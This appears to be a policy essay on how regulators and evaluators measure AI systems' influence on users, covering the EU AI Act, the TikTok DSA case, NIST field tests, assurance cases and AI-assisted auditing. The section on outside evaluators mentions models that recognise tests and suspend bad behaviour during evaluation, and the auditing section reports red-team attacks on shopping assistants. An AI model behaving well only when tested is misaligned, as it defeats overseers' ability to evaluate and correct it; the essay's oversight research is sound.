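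In other ways the ban is narrow. It does not cover lawful persuasion, and the Commission wants it read narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a shopping assistant has 100 million customers and misleads one in 200 into spending an extra €3, which makes 500,000 distorted purchases. The number of people affected counts towards the seriousness of the harm, but the Commission also expects the effect on each person to be significant, and a €3 loss is not significant. Consumer law might still apply.

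### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency called automation bias.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended European Union rules exempt systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If office B decides benefit claims, it could lawfully use its current assistant for more than three years before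 Article 14 applies.

In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warnings did not reduce the shift in attitudes. A developer therefore has little reason to expect that an on-screen warning or a page in the manual would meet the awareness requirement.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose the more demanding standard of judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly difficult ways to achieve this: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. The physicians who used CORA did better than they had alone but worse than CORA would have done, so they did not achieve the third. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

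Article 14 doesn't require a planted-error test or any other measurement. Technical standards could, and the EU postponed the rules partly because those standards were late. A standard could require developers to report how many serious errors trained overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly reject. The duty would then concern overseers' performance rather than their awareness.

### Manipulation in the code of practice

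The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. It names four risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, or among people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Developers can choose among many kinds of evaluation, including question sets, simulations and studies with people. A developer could therefore rely largely on tests of its model's capabilities, without measuring how ordinary users' decisions change.

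Unintended influence also fits the definition poorly. The agent with no assigned lean kept favouring the same analytical options, although nobody was pursuing a strategy. The effect may be large if thousands of analysts follow that preference, but it is hard to call it strategic distortion.

### TikTok and effects on users

The DSA comes closer to requiring evidence about users. At least once a year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 makes them consider how their recommenders contribute to those risks, while Article 35 requires effective measures against them. The platforms must also pay for an annual independent audit of whether they comply. Auditors can test a recommender, but they don't have to run an experiment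 on its users.

Researchers can ask a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data if they need it to study systemic risks. The Commission's rules, which took effect in October 2025, give individual viewing histories and A/B test results as examples of such data. With A/B test results, researchers could study effects on users without recruiting thousands of people themselves. Platforms can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

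The European Commission's case against TikTok tests how much evidence about users a platform has to produce. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticises features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It based these findings on TikTok's documents and internal data, published research and interviews with experts.

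*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the DSA makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The Commission issued further findings in July, about the protection of minors. On 6 November it issued a third set, about repeated recommendations of videos on subjects such as sadness and body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). All three sets are preliminary. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

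The November findings are the most relevant to output monitoring because they concern videos that a moderator would approve. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and focused on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials argued that such videos could seem harmless individually but do damage through repetition. They said they didn't need access to the exact algorithm.

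TikTok has a measure against this, called dispersion, which is meant to stop the feed from showing too many similar videos in a row. But Isola found that TikTok's 2025 risk assessment supported its rating of the remaining risk with figures on the removal of rule-breaking videos. Those figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove. The assessment also measured other tools by how many people used them, not by their effects. Apparently, a platform can rely on output monitoring even in a risk assessment about effects on users.

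Better evidence may have been available. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, according to which the company had withheld changes meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users. A 16-year-old in that group took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with users who received the changes could show whether the changes help users in general, though not whether they would have helped him. A company that withholds a safeguard to measure its effect needs a rule, set in advance, for ending the experiment early.

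Independent researchers can't check the Commission's testing methods, which it keeps secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. Some of its results fit public research, though. It found that tapping "Not Interested" stops working after a while, and Kaplan and colleagues saw unwanted topics return once their test accounts started watching them again.

The Commission wants TikTok to recommend what users explicitly ask for, rather than infer their interests from how long they watch. On Twitter, a feed based on stated preferences was less angry but more one-sided. Such a feed might not protect a depressed teenager, who could well ask for sad videos. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026), Dittmer argues for binding design rules instead of quick fixes. Such rules would be easier to enforce, but regulators would still need evidence about users to know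 which designs to ban.

### Field tests and certificates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried adding ordinary users to its evaluations. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme began in 2024 and has three levels. Model testing checks what an AI application can do. In red-teaming, people try to make it fail, and in field testing, people use it under normal conditions.

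The pilot used three modest tasks: discussing television series without spoiling the plot, planning meals for people with different needs, and giving travel information. NIST combined testers' questionnaire answers with reviewers' labels of the conversations. The pilot mainly tested the method, so it provides little evidence of how far any assistant changes people's decisions. A field test could measure this by randomly assigning some testers to plan a trip without the assistant, or with one that favours a different route.

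*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent certification based on what happens when people use an AI system. It compares this with car safety, where buyers rely on tests and incident records as well as the maker's account of how it built the car. The paper distinguishes outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, from outcomes, which are the effects on people and institutions over time.

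Their economic argument draws on George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers can't tell a trustworthy AI system from an untrustworthy one that is advertised the same way, they won't pay more for it, and careful developers can't recover what they spend on making their systems trustworthy. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this, because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses helps its competitors and gives evidence to people who may sue it. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

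Certifying an AI system by its outcomes is harder than certifying a car. A hospital that uses the system may have good results because its doctors are good or its patients are less ill, so the certifier needs to compare results with and without the system for similar doctors and patients. The same system may also improve decisions at one hospital and worsen them at another where doctors have half as long to check its advice, so a certificate would have to cover a particular use of a particular version. Good outcomes also would not prove that anyone checks the system's work.

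### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have gained more access to two AI developers. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six people from METR would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

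This access could make it easier to detect a model that behaves well only during tests. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that capable models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The European Commission cites a system that suspends bad behaviour during an evaluation as an example of a deceptive technique. The AI Act may prohibit such a technique if it is likely to cause significant harm.

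The scope of each agreement determines whether the evaluators may examine effects on users. Most of the organisations OpenAI chose are known for studying models rather than the people who use them, but METR has also run a randomised trial of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. If the company agreed, an evaluator with an employee's access could examine past A/B tests and see which outcomes the company had measured.

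### An assurance case for one claim

Regulators can make little use of even good evidence without an explanation of what it supports. An assurance case gives that explanation by setting out a claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. Engineers have long used assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

Suppose the supplier of office B's assistant claims that the assistant's preference changes reviewers' decisions by less than 10 points, measured by the flip rate. The supplier first has to specify which version of the assistant, which reviewers and which decisions the claim covers. It might then argue that a randomised exercise found a low flip rate and was similar enough to ordinary work for the result to apply there.

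| What must be true | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The flip rate in the exercise is below 10 points | A randomised trial whose upper confidence limit is below 10 | A flip rate of 7 points with an upper limit of 13 |
| The cases resemble real ones | Recent borderline cases, chosen by someone who hasn't seen the AI's advice | Real cases are longer or leave more room for judgement |
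| Reviewers behave as usual | Similar reviewing times in the exercise and at work | Reviewers take twice as long in the exercise |
| The assistant argues as usual | A comparison of transcripts from the exercise and from work | At work it presents only one option |
| No group of reviewers is much easier to influence | Results by experience and type of decision | New staff have a flip rate of 30 points |
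| The assistant hasn't changed | Records of the model, its instructions and its data sources | An update after the exercise |

The supplier has to show that the true flip rate is unlikely to be as high as 10 points, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't support the claim. In an exercise with 800 independent decisions, the 95% upper limit would be about 5.8 points above the measured rate, so the measured rate would have to be below about 4.2 points. An assistant with no influence would pass 88% of the time, and one with a true flip rate of 5 points would pass only about 41% of the time. A supplier whose assistant meets the standard may therefore need a larger trial to show it.

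An average can also hide a serious problem. If one reviewer in ten has a flip rate of 50 points and the others have a rate of zero, the average is 5. A claim based on that average would be true, but it should give little reassurance to a person whose application went to that one reviewer.

Some defeaters show that the claim is false, while others only remove the reason to believe it. If new staff have a flip rate of 30 points, a claim that covers every group is false. If the supplier updates the model, the old flip rate may still be correct, but nobody will know until someone repeats the exercise. The case should state who has to do that and what happens in the meantime.

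Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, sets similar conditions for relying on software that nobody fully understands. The conditions include explicit assumptions, evidence others can inspect, a responsible person, a record of what remains unknown, and upkeep as the system changes. Dykstra also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", which in this example would be the time between the update and the withdrawal of the claim. If the supplier updates the model on Monday and office B learns of it in March, the office may spend months relying on a claim nobody has retested.

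An assurance case can also become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had been a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A supplier that believes its assistant is harmless could make the same mistake, so someone with no stake in the result should look for reasons the case could be wrong.

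### When AI helps the auditor

Auditors increasingly use AI themselves, and it can influence them too. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in conversational shopping assistants, both with and without AI help. One AI agent suggested ways to provoke a failure, another assessed whether the assistant's response was a failure, and a third drafted the report. The auditors made the final decisions.

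With AI help, the average success rate of auditors' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each auditor tried a wider range of attacks. This benefit is large and worth keeping, but the AI's suggestions also shaped what auditors tried next and sometimes narrowed their search. Auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes.

Accepting an AI's assessment isn't necessarily a mistake, since the AI may have been right. A high acceptance rate is therefore ambiguous, like the 90 agreements in office B's log. If two auditors use the same AI and agree on 95 of 100 conversations, a regulator shouldn't count their judgements as two independent opinions.

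Park and colleagues also interviewed four responsible AI practitioners. The practitioners wanted to know what an audit had covered, how it had produced each finding and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a repair. They also thought the auditing agents themselves need evaluation and maintenance.

The methods for detecting influence on clerks and doctors can also be used on auditors. Auditors could record their own verdict on a random fifth of conversations before seeing the AI's. The person in charge of the audit could plant wrong AI assessments among the rest, including missed failures and false alarms, and correct them before the report goes out. If auditors miss most of the planted errors, the report should present its findings as the AI's assessments with light human review.

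Auditors can rely on AI more when searching for failures than when judging them. An unusual suggestion from an AI does little harm if it leads nowhere, so auditors can use many of them, provided they first spend some time exploring alone. A wrong verdict, however, can hide a failure or condemn a sound system. When a verdict decides whether a system goes into use, a second auditor should read the original conversation without seeing the AI's assessment or the first auditor's.
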